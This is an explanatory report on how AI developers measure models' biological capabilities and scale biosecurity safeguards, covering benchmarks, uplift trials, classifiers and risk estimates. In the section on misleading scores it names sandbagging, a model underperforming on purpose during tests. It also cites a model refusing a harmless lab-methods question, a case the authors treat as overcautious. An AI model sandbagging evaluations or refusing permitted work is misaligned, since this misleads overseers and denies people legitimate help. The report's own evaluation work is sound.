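# Matching biosecurity safeguards to measured AI capabilities

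## What it means to match biological safeguards to measured AI capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that work in ordinary language have become good at biology. The skills that help a scientist develop a vaccine could also help someone make a biological weapon, so AI companies, and increasingly governments, try to base the strength of a model's protections on what tests show it can do. A model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon needs many more protections than a weak model does, and its developer should have them in place before the public can use it. Developers should also adjust a model's protections when its test results change.

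Matching safeguards to measured capability is meant to avoid the problems of two simpler policies. Blocking biology in every model would prevent a great deal of harmless work. Waiting for evidence of real harm would leave developers acting too late in a pandemic. The effectiveness of the approach is limited by the quality of the measurements.

### Biology as a dual-use field

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, materials and techniques serve good and harmful ends, often until quite late in the work. An AI developer who sees only a request therefore learns little about the person who made it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two examples of dual use. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high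 blood pressure, started from toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

Even an investigation may not show what that person wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases in which users evaded its controls and disguised their research. These users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out. The broadcaster KEYT reported that Anthropic had counted about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days.

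A model could be dangerous in a novice's hands if it could stand in for a human teacher. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Karnofsky (2024) argued that few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them want to. A model that could answer questions as they came up and look at pictures of the work in progress would give any determined user an expert adviser.

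A model might help a trained team work faster or develop a weapon that nobody has made before. There are fewer experts than novices, but experts may be able to do more harm. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports full agreement only on the need to measure help to low-skilled people, though several companies also watch for help to people with doctorates. Anthropic has a threshold for each group. CB-1 applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 applies when it can replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel one.

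*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report by a US scientific advisory committee, stressed that a biological threat becomes real only when someone produces the agent, and that production remains a significant bottleneck. A model can supply knowledge without supplying a laboratory or materials, so a high score on a biology test is evidence about only one part of the risk.

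### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it is willing or allowed to do. A tester might ask the model why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes on that year's International AI Safety Report. A model that refuses such questions may still be able to answer them, so testers have to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. Karnofsky warned that a model that looks incapable may do much better with different prompts, further training or more tools.

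Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Researchers could measure it by giving one group of novices a model and another only search engines and textbooks, then comparing how well the two groups do the same laboratory work with a harmless substitute for a dangerous biological agent.

Measured uplift depends on the baseline. If researchers always compare a new model with the best tools of the day, uplift can seem flat even as models' absolute ability rises, so some companies have fixed the comparison at the online resources of a particular year. The Frontier Model Forum regards the right choice of baseline as an open question. A related idea is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. A company could abuse this idea by arguing that its dangerous model adds little risk because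 its rivals' models are dangerous too. Anthropic (2023) ruled out that argument in its first safety policy, saying it would encourage a race to the bottom.

A capability threshold is a specified level of AI ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagined someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who had perhaps $50,000 and six months. Evaluators can't test this directly because that would mean building weapons, so they set easier tasks. A careful developer leaves a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the threshold is near.

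A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of misuse, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. One important kind is the classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes any it flags as dangerous. When the classifier on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a biology question, the system sends the question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This rerouting is called a fallback. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags, such as a question from a student revising for an exam, and a false negative is a dangerous request that it misses.

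Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. If a model could give a novice real help, and its classifier catches nearly every attempt to get that help, the residual risk is the chance that someone succeeds through an attempt the classifier misses. In 2024, sixteen companies pledged to keep developing and deploying a model only if they judged that its residual risks would stay below thresholds set in advance.

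An if-then commitment is a promise, made in advance, that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose model reaches the stated capability may release it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer who cannot meet those conditions must wait.

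### The kinds of safeguard and how fast they can change

Safeguards differ a good deal in how quickly a developer can alter them once a model is in use.

| Safeguard | How it works | Changing it after release |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The developer leaves dangerous material out of what the model learns from | Very slow: needs a new training run |
| Refusal training | The developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Slow: needs further training and an updated model |
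| Filters, including classifiers | Separate software blocks or reroutes dangerous requests and answers | Weeks to retrain; less to adjust how readily a filter fires |
| Monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns of use over time | Fast, but often acts after the model has answered |
| Access checks | The developer decides who may use a model, or a less restricted form of it | Fast to withdraw access; slower to build a way of vetting people |
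| Weight security | The developer protects the model itself from theft | Slow to strengthen; useless once a thief has a copy |

The slowness of the first row matters in practice because, as Karnofsky noted, a developer who finds more dangerous material after training would have to repeat an expensive training run to remove it. The removal could also damage the model's useful knowledge of biology, since facts about viruses matter to vaccine research too. There are techniques for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but the Frontier Model Forum, in a separate survey of biological safeguards, reports that others may be able to reverse them with modest effort.

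Classifiers are easier to change because they sit outside the main model. Anthropic took several weeks to revise its classifier for Fable 5 in August 2026. Staff rewrote the rules describing permitted and blocked content, consulted experts, prepared new training data, then retrained and tested the classifier. In the company's tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Many classifiers produce a probability score, so a developer can also move the cut-off without retraining. A looser cut-off blocks fewer harmless questions but generally misses more dangerous ones.

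Weight security is the hardest safeguard to improve quickly, because a single weak point can defeat the other protections. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Someone who obtains the weights can remove refusal training and run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or access checks. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights.

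Protections that take a long time to build have to be ready before a model becomes dangerous, while a developer can adjust filters and access as evidence comes in. Most developers combine several protections. In an early-2026 risk report, Anthropic lists classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, weight security, payments to outsiders who find flaws, threat intelligence and a rapid-response process as safeguards for its more capable models. Combining protections helps most when they fail for different reasons, because two filters that miss the same things protect little better than one.

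### Where if-then commitments came from

The researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR, developed the idea in 2023. Anthropic credited both when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. The policy set out "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that tell laboratories how to handle dangerous organisms. Each level described a set of capabilities and the safeguards needed to store and release a model that had them. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for it to protect.

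Anthropic admitted that the analogy with laboratories is imperfect. Biosafety levels deal with pathogens that scientists have already studied, whereas the higher AI levels described systems that nobody had built. The company therefore defined only the next level in detail and committed to defining each later one before it was needed. A footnote added that a model could drop to a lower level if society's defences against biological attack improved.

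OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, described it to a wider audience as "if-then commitments" in his Carnegie paper of September 2024. He presented it as a compromise between people who expected dangerous capabilities soon and people who doubted they would ever come, because the doubters would be agreeing to little more than a programme of tests. He did not think voluntary promises would withstand commercial pressure for long, and he wanted regulation to follow. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

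The National Academies' report of March 2025 used "if-then" differently. It covered specialised tools trained on biological data, and recommended that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute monitor the data as well as the tools. For example, if researchers assembled a dataset linking viral sequences to severity of disease, then the agencies should evaluate whether models could predict or design that trait. Meeting the condition triggers an evaluation, whereas in a company's if-then policy it triggers safeguards. Monitoring the data can give early warning, because these tools cannot learn about a trait until someone has recorded data on it. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary on the report, praised the method for avoiding restrictions based on speculation.

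Ongoing monitoring is more useful than a single assessment because findings about AI capability can soon need revisiting. In 2025, the National Academies found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. By February 2026, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* was describing a heavily modified virus that researchers had generated with biological AI models. The virus infects bacteria, not people, so it falls well short of the pandemic threat that most worried the committee, but a rule based on the 2025 finding would already have needed review.

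### Two errors, and who pays for them

A developer can err by over-restriction, blocking people who mean no harm, or by under-protection, leaving dangerous help within reach of someone who does.

Safeguards that block too much waste the time of scientists, doctors and students, and may deprive patients of a treatment. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. After the August revision, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

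The researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick described a smaller case in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), published on bede.im. They asked two Claude models and four open-weight models how a laboratory method for preparing clinical samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered, one of the open-weight models for about five cents. Quick, who wrote the question, gave Opus 5 75%. The open-weight models scored between 60% and 75% at the same effort setting, and two reached 85% at a higher one. One question marked by one judge is weak evidence about which models are better. The refusal is more informative, because it withheld nothing that the two researchers could not get elsewhere and gave them a reason to rely on models that no developer can withdraw.

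Too little protection could do far more harm to the general public, including people who have never used the model and had no say in its release. Anthropic gave the possibility of catastrophe as its reason for accepting so many false positives at launch. Companies still face pressure to loosen safeguards, because blocked customers complain at once and the victims of a future attack cannot. However, a filter also weakens a defence if it blocks people developing vaccines and treatments, work the National Academies' committee wanted AI tools to speed up in an outbreak.

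Developers try to limit both errors by repeating a cycle with each new model. They first test what the model can do. Anthropic's assessments, for example, found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Developers then judge how much danger that implies, given who might misuse the model and what other obstacles those people would face. Depending on the danger, they hold the model back or release it with safeguards to match, as Anthropic did with its very broad classifier. They check that the safeguards block dangerous requests and allow harmless ones. Then they make revisions, which may mean retraining a filter, as in August 2026, or rewriting the thresholds and promises themselves.

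## How a model's biological capabilities are measured

Developers and outside testers have five main ways to measure what a model can do in biology. The cheapest is a set of exam questions that software can mark, and the most expensive is a trial that puts more than a hundred people in a laboratory for weeks. Cheap tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but answering questions is very different from making a weapon. A laboratory trial resembles that work more closely, but developers have usually released newer models before the results are published.

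| Kind of evidence | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Exam questions for the model alone | Percentage correct, often beside an expert score | Whether a person could make use of the answers |
| Multi-step computer tasks | A goal, some data and software tools | Share of tasks completed | Whether the product would work in a laboratory |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists' time with the model | Written findings and a judgement, seldom a number | How often ordinary users would get the same help |
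| Uplift trials on paper | People with and without a model, who write plans or answer questions | Difference in marks | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Randomised laboratory trials | People with and without a model, who do real experiments with safe materials | Difference in completion rates | What newer models or more practised users would achieve |

### Question sets

A benchmark is a set of questions that every model is asked. The most informative one for biosecurity is probably the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments and often include an image. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners pick up at work and rarely write down, and SecureBio meant the answers to be impossible to look up.

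*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) A blind guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague.

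Those experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI's 2025 review of the biological tests at eight AI companies. OpenAI's o3, which beat 94% of the experts, had the best score at that point, 43.8%. It still got more than half the questions wrong, at least under this marking scheme.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude models went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers nine companies and more than a dozen measures, shows the leading models ahead of human experts. In one of SecureBio's pre-release assessments, a model scored higher on the VCT than any other it had tested.

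A high score is harder to interpret. Question sets made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's when Epoch AI reviewed them, and some resembled a science quiz. In one popular set, the model has to find an error inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a real attacker could read the correct version. Epoch AI rated the VCT well above comparable tests for practical relevance but remained wary of inferring uplift from any test in this format. It concluded that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a good score is ambiguous.

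That makes question sets most useful for clearing weak models. Once a model passes, a developer needs some other kind of evidence.

### Multi-step computer tasks

Some newer tests have the model carry out tasks as an agent, meaning it can write and run code, use specialist software and correct its own mistakes over many steps. The result is usually the share of tasks it completes, reported alongside an expert's score where testers have one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that agents beat the median human expert on three such tasks: designing DNA fragments, getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, and programming laboratory robots.

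Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of how a tool works, in some cases to limit misuse. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding the details protects much less than the developers hoped.

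Testers are also trying to make their tests more like real research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. (A wet lab is one where people handle biological samples.) OpenAI was concerned that tests built from the polished figures in scientific papers miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that everyday laboratory work produces.

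The safety document for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models describes two more tests, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) identifies as unfamiliar. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model can't have memorised these results, but 21 is a small sample. In the other, an outside company used harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself.

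All of these tests produce only computer files. A design can pass automated grading and still fail in living cells, and a simulated laboratory includes only the faults its programmers thought of. The results are fairly direct evidence of ability at digital work, such as designing a sequence, but much weaker evidence of ability at the physical steps.

### Expert red-teaming

In a red-teaming exercise, specialists act as attackers, try to get dangerous help from a model, and then judge what they got. They can follow up on a promising answer, which a fixed list of questions can't do, and they may find a problem nobody thought to test for.

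*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the value of having experts probe a model for dangerous answers as "existence proofs". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One dangerous answer proves that the model can give it, but not how often a non-expert would get the same answer or whether it would improve on what that person could find online. Experts know which questions to ask and can tell when a reply is wrong, so their success may overstate what a beginner could do. Finding no dangerous answers isn't very reassuring if the experts were short of time or poor at prompting.

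Gupta and colleagues point out that early assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on expert judgement, without a control group or a threshold fixed in advance. Anthropic has since run expert exercises on its Mythos models. Outsiders often can't tell how good an exercise was. Epoch AI noticed, for instance, that OpenAI did not specify in its published account of o3 whether the people who red-teamed the model for biological risk were experts.

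### Uplift trials on paper

An uplift trial adds a comparison between people who have the model and people who have only the internet. When the trial is done on paper, participants write a plan or answer a set of questions, and ideally the markers don't know who had the model.

RAND ran an early trial of this kind with 15 teams, using models from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a model and those of teams without one. Two years later, Anthropic reported a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some of them used Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer errors that would have caused the plan to fail. Anthropic attributed the difference from RAND's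 result to better models.

Anthropic published little about the marking, which makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that the company's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the internet group's score of 25%. That is 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether a score could exceed 100%. Some secrecy is reasonable in this field because a detailed marking scheme for weapons plans would be useful to an attacker, but Anthropic could have disclosed the range of possible marks without helping one.

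Amazon ran a much larger trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. It had 527 participants across the four CBRN domains, including 139 in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with an unreleased Amazon model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped with writing a plan separately from how much it helped with improving one.

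Amazon set its rule for "material uplift" in advance. On at least one measure, the model had to produce an improvement that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met this rule, and biology showed the least sign of uplift of the four domains. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in 19% of the biology cases. The model could apparently teach well, at least some of the time, without making people's plans much better than a search engine did.

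Amazon's result does not refute Anthropic's. The companies tested different models with different marking schemes, and Amazon's demanding rule could miss a modest gain. Each company was also assessing its own product. Nobody can check a plan of this sort by carrying it out, so the marks in both trials are experts' opinions of what would happen.

Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. They gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Six were sets of questions and two were multi-step computer jobs. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through the question sets, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one computer job each, with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from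 halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues' headline result was that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the range they give for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so they grow faster than accuracy does. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times. That is still a large gain, although novices with models got most questions wrong.

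On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, against 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other question sets that had an expert score. Models made no clear difference on one of the multi-step jobs, where people scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Everyone doing that job had received the key scientific paper beforehand, which may have left less for a model to contribute. The study's main weakness is its small number of participants. Ten people produced all the answers on the question sets. Everyone also knew whether they were using a model.

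### Randomised trials in the laboratory

Laboratory trials are rare because they are slow and expensive. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for a model to help.

The largest public trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to one organiser's account, published by METR (2026), it was meant to find out whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders and had a say in parts of the design, but no authority over it.

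In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

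The trial had five tasks, all using safe materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group had completed the stage.

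The trial's weak point is that few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to do so, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that models have no effect. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

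That upper figure may be the most useful result for policy. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success was very unlikely for people like these in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* includes forecasters' attempts at a separate problem, estimating what a larger effect would mean for the chance of an outbreak.

### Why the paper and laboratory results diverge

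Novices in Zhang's study and Active Site's used many of the same models in the same year, yet one group improved greatly and the other hardly at all. Low statistical power may explain some of the gap, but two other possible explanations lead to very different expectations about future models.

On one reading, laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey, such as keeping samples sterile and recognising healthy cells by eye, which people learn by watching and doing. Several of Hong and colleagues' findings fit this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells. If this reading is right, models that score better on question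 sets will do little for novices until someone finds a better way to teach physical skills.

The other interpretation is that the 2025 models gave bad advice and the participants were not good at using them. The best evidence for this comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on the DNA task, whose first step, choosing components, can be done entirely on a computer. The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the problem seemed to be their lab work.

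The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several components, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used an incorrect combination, and another four used the right components with the wrong method. That left 29 who had a chance of succeeding at the bench. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, about double the 21% that the original count implied.

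These numbers weaken the idea that physical skill was the only obstacle, but they don't disprove it. Seventeen people had the right components and method and still failed. The 41% may also overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who made the right choices on the computer could have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with the correct materials.

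The results across tasks also suggest that manual skill alone doesn't explain how well novices do. People traditionally learn to grow cells beside an experienced colleague, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it alone. The DNA task, which has a large computational element, went much worse than expected. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They consider this kind of expert judgement the real barrier for novices, and it is also the ability that the VCT is designed to measure in models.

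The second reading seems stronger for the DNA task, but the evidence on producing the virus is too limited to favour either. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that the older models performed much worse with badly written prompts. They reasonably expect a repeat of the trial to find more uplift, but only a repeat could confirm this. The *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* review still relied on the 2025 trial for its laboratory evidence a year later.

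A repeat of the trial might also recruit different people. The same review suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Thresholds such as CB-1 refer to people with basic technical training. Only half of Active Site's participants were studying biological subjects, and nearly all were beginners in the laboratory, so the trial may have tested a weaker group than the one the threshold describes.

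### How scores mislead

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Epoch AI found that most public biology question sets had become saturated quickly. People sometimes use the word more loosely. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated once Claude had passed the expert baseline, which Epoch AI thought was probably a mistake, because the best model still scored below 44%. A test can still measure improvement after a model passes the experts, but once scores approach the maximum, a developer who relies on it will not see the next improvement.

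Poor elicitation also hides ability. In the novice study, models working alone often did better than people using them. On one molecular biology set, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants given models never uploaded an image, although all of the models could have processed a photograph of a failing experiment. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

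A trial with unpractised users is still useful, because most people who might misuse a model would be unpractised too. But it cannot set an upper limit on how much the model could help, because a determined person could practise using it and would have longer than eight weeks to do so.

A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* summarises an argument for using repeatable tests despite sandbagging, poor elicitation and the tests' loose connection to real harm. Wrongly clearing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one, so waiting for a perfect trial also carries risk.

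Marking refusals as wrong answers makes a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model would answer 60% of a question set correctly but declines half of the questions on safety grounds. If the refused questions are as hard as the rest, the model scores 30%. A later version with looser safeguards would then appear to have improved sharply at biology, even if it only refused fewer questions.

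SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biosecurity-related tests, from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines, into a single score, using a method Epoch AI developed for measuring general ability. SecureBio runs each test with identical settings so that the scores are comparable. Scores have clearly risen over successive generations, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* attributes the drop to added safeguards that block risky tasks. If so, the lower scores don't show that those models are worse at biology.

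One remedy is to mark only the questions that a model answers. This "refusal-corrected" score changed the ranking in the pre-release assessment that produced the record VCT result. On two other question sets, it put Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 ahead of the new model, though they had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Scores corrected for that many refusals are unreliable. If a model refuses the hardest or most dangerous questions, its corrected score will be too high and will leave out the questions most relevant to a weapon.

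Refusal rates also change from one day to the next. In another SecureBio test, which measures how often models answer rather than refuse, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to about 57% in early November (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026). An ability score that counts refusals as failures could change just as abruptly, even if the model's ability stayed the same.

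Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better, but it requires the developer's cooperation. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of the same model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Because the testers had a version without safeguards, they could be more confident that refusals were not hiding such a jump.

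Even a sound result goes out of date. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and the analysis of what had gone wrong in the DNA task followed in November. By then, developers had replaced every model the participants used. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report and finished four days before the model's release. A company that needs evidence before a launch will therefore rely mostly on quick tests of the new model and on laboratory trials of models it has already replaced.

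## Turning test results into risk estimates and decisions

Question sets and laboratory trials measure ability. They don't show how many people might die if the developer released the model without safeguards, or whether a particular safeguard would be worth the research it blocks. Estimating harm from ability takes some multiplication and a lot of guesswork, and the guesses often affect the estimate more than the test results do.

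### From a test score to expected harm

The usual way to estimate risk is to multiply three numbers: how many people try to cause harm in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this twice for each type of attack, once with AI and once without, and takes the difference as the harm that AI adds. It then adjusts for how the developer releases the model, using a factor that is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for access limited to vetted users, and can be higher for open weights.

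Capability tests mainly help with the chance of success. Someone has to estimate the other two numbers from history or expert opinion.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied the method in much more detail to a single scenario, for the research organisation GovAI. One person, or a group of up to five, deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti broke the chain into six numbers:

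- how many people have the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Counts of degrees provide good evidence for the first number, and natural epidemics provide it for the last. Righetti pieced the others together from past terrorist plots, interviews and surveys. To judge how long a would-be attacker would keep trying, he checked his figures against studies of diets and gym memberships.

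Righetti then supposed that AI had passed two tests. In the first, a laboratory trial, AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, graduates with AI wrote attack plans that a panel of security experts rated as satisfactory. The table shows the main estimates before and after this assumption, with no safeguards in place. Brackets give 90% ranges.

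| Estimate | Baseline | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs who could make the virus | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| People able to do it in practice | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

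Expected deaths are the number of deaths an epidemic would cause, multiplied by the chance that it happens. Most years would have no actual deaths from such an epidemic. Using the US government's value of about $8.75 million per statistical life, Righetti valued the extra 12,000 expected deaths at roughly $100 billion a year.

The number of capable people rises about elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable are graduates. Righetti assumed that a graduate is much less likely to attempt an attack than someone with a biology doctorate. He also assumed that more people would try if they were more likely to succeed, which has a large effect on the estimate. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if 10% of graduates could make the virus and nothing else changed, and below 33,000 if one graduate in a million wanted to try and nothing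 else changed. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. A capability evaluation measures the change in how many people could make the virus, but not the change in how many want to try.

Righetti also estimated that, of the people who put in a month's work on a weapon, only about a third would still be working on it after three months, and 8% after a year. The typical expert he surveyed gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months' effort and 7% after twelve. On those figures, the few who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the successes. This suggests that a model would add the most risk by helping people succeed before they lose interest, which makes short laboratory trials more relevant than they might seem. Active Site's eight-week trial found nothing close to the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario.

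Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their median figures were a little lower, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support than independent forecasts would have been. Their uncertainty also grew in the later steps of the calculation, with ranges spanning a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for deaths.

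Righetti concluded that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction" and favoured targeted safeguards that don't affect most scientific uses. The estimate covers only lone attackers, so the total biological risk from such a model would be higher.

### What the forecasters expected

Some of Righetti's inputs came from a larger survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises. In this 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people who had done well in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

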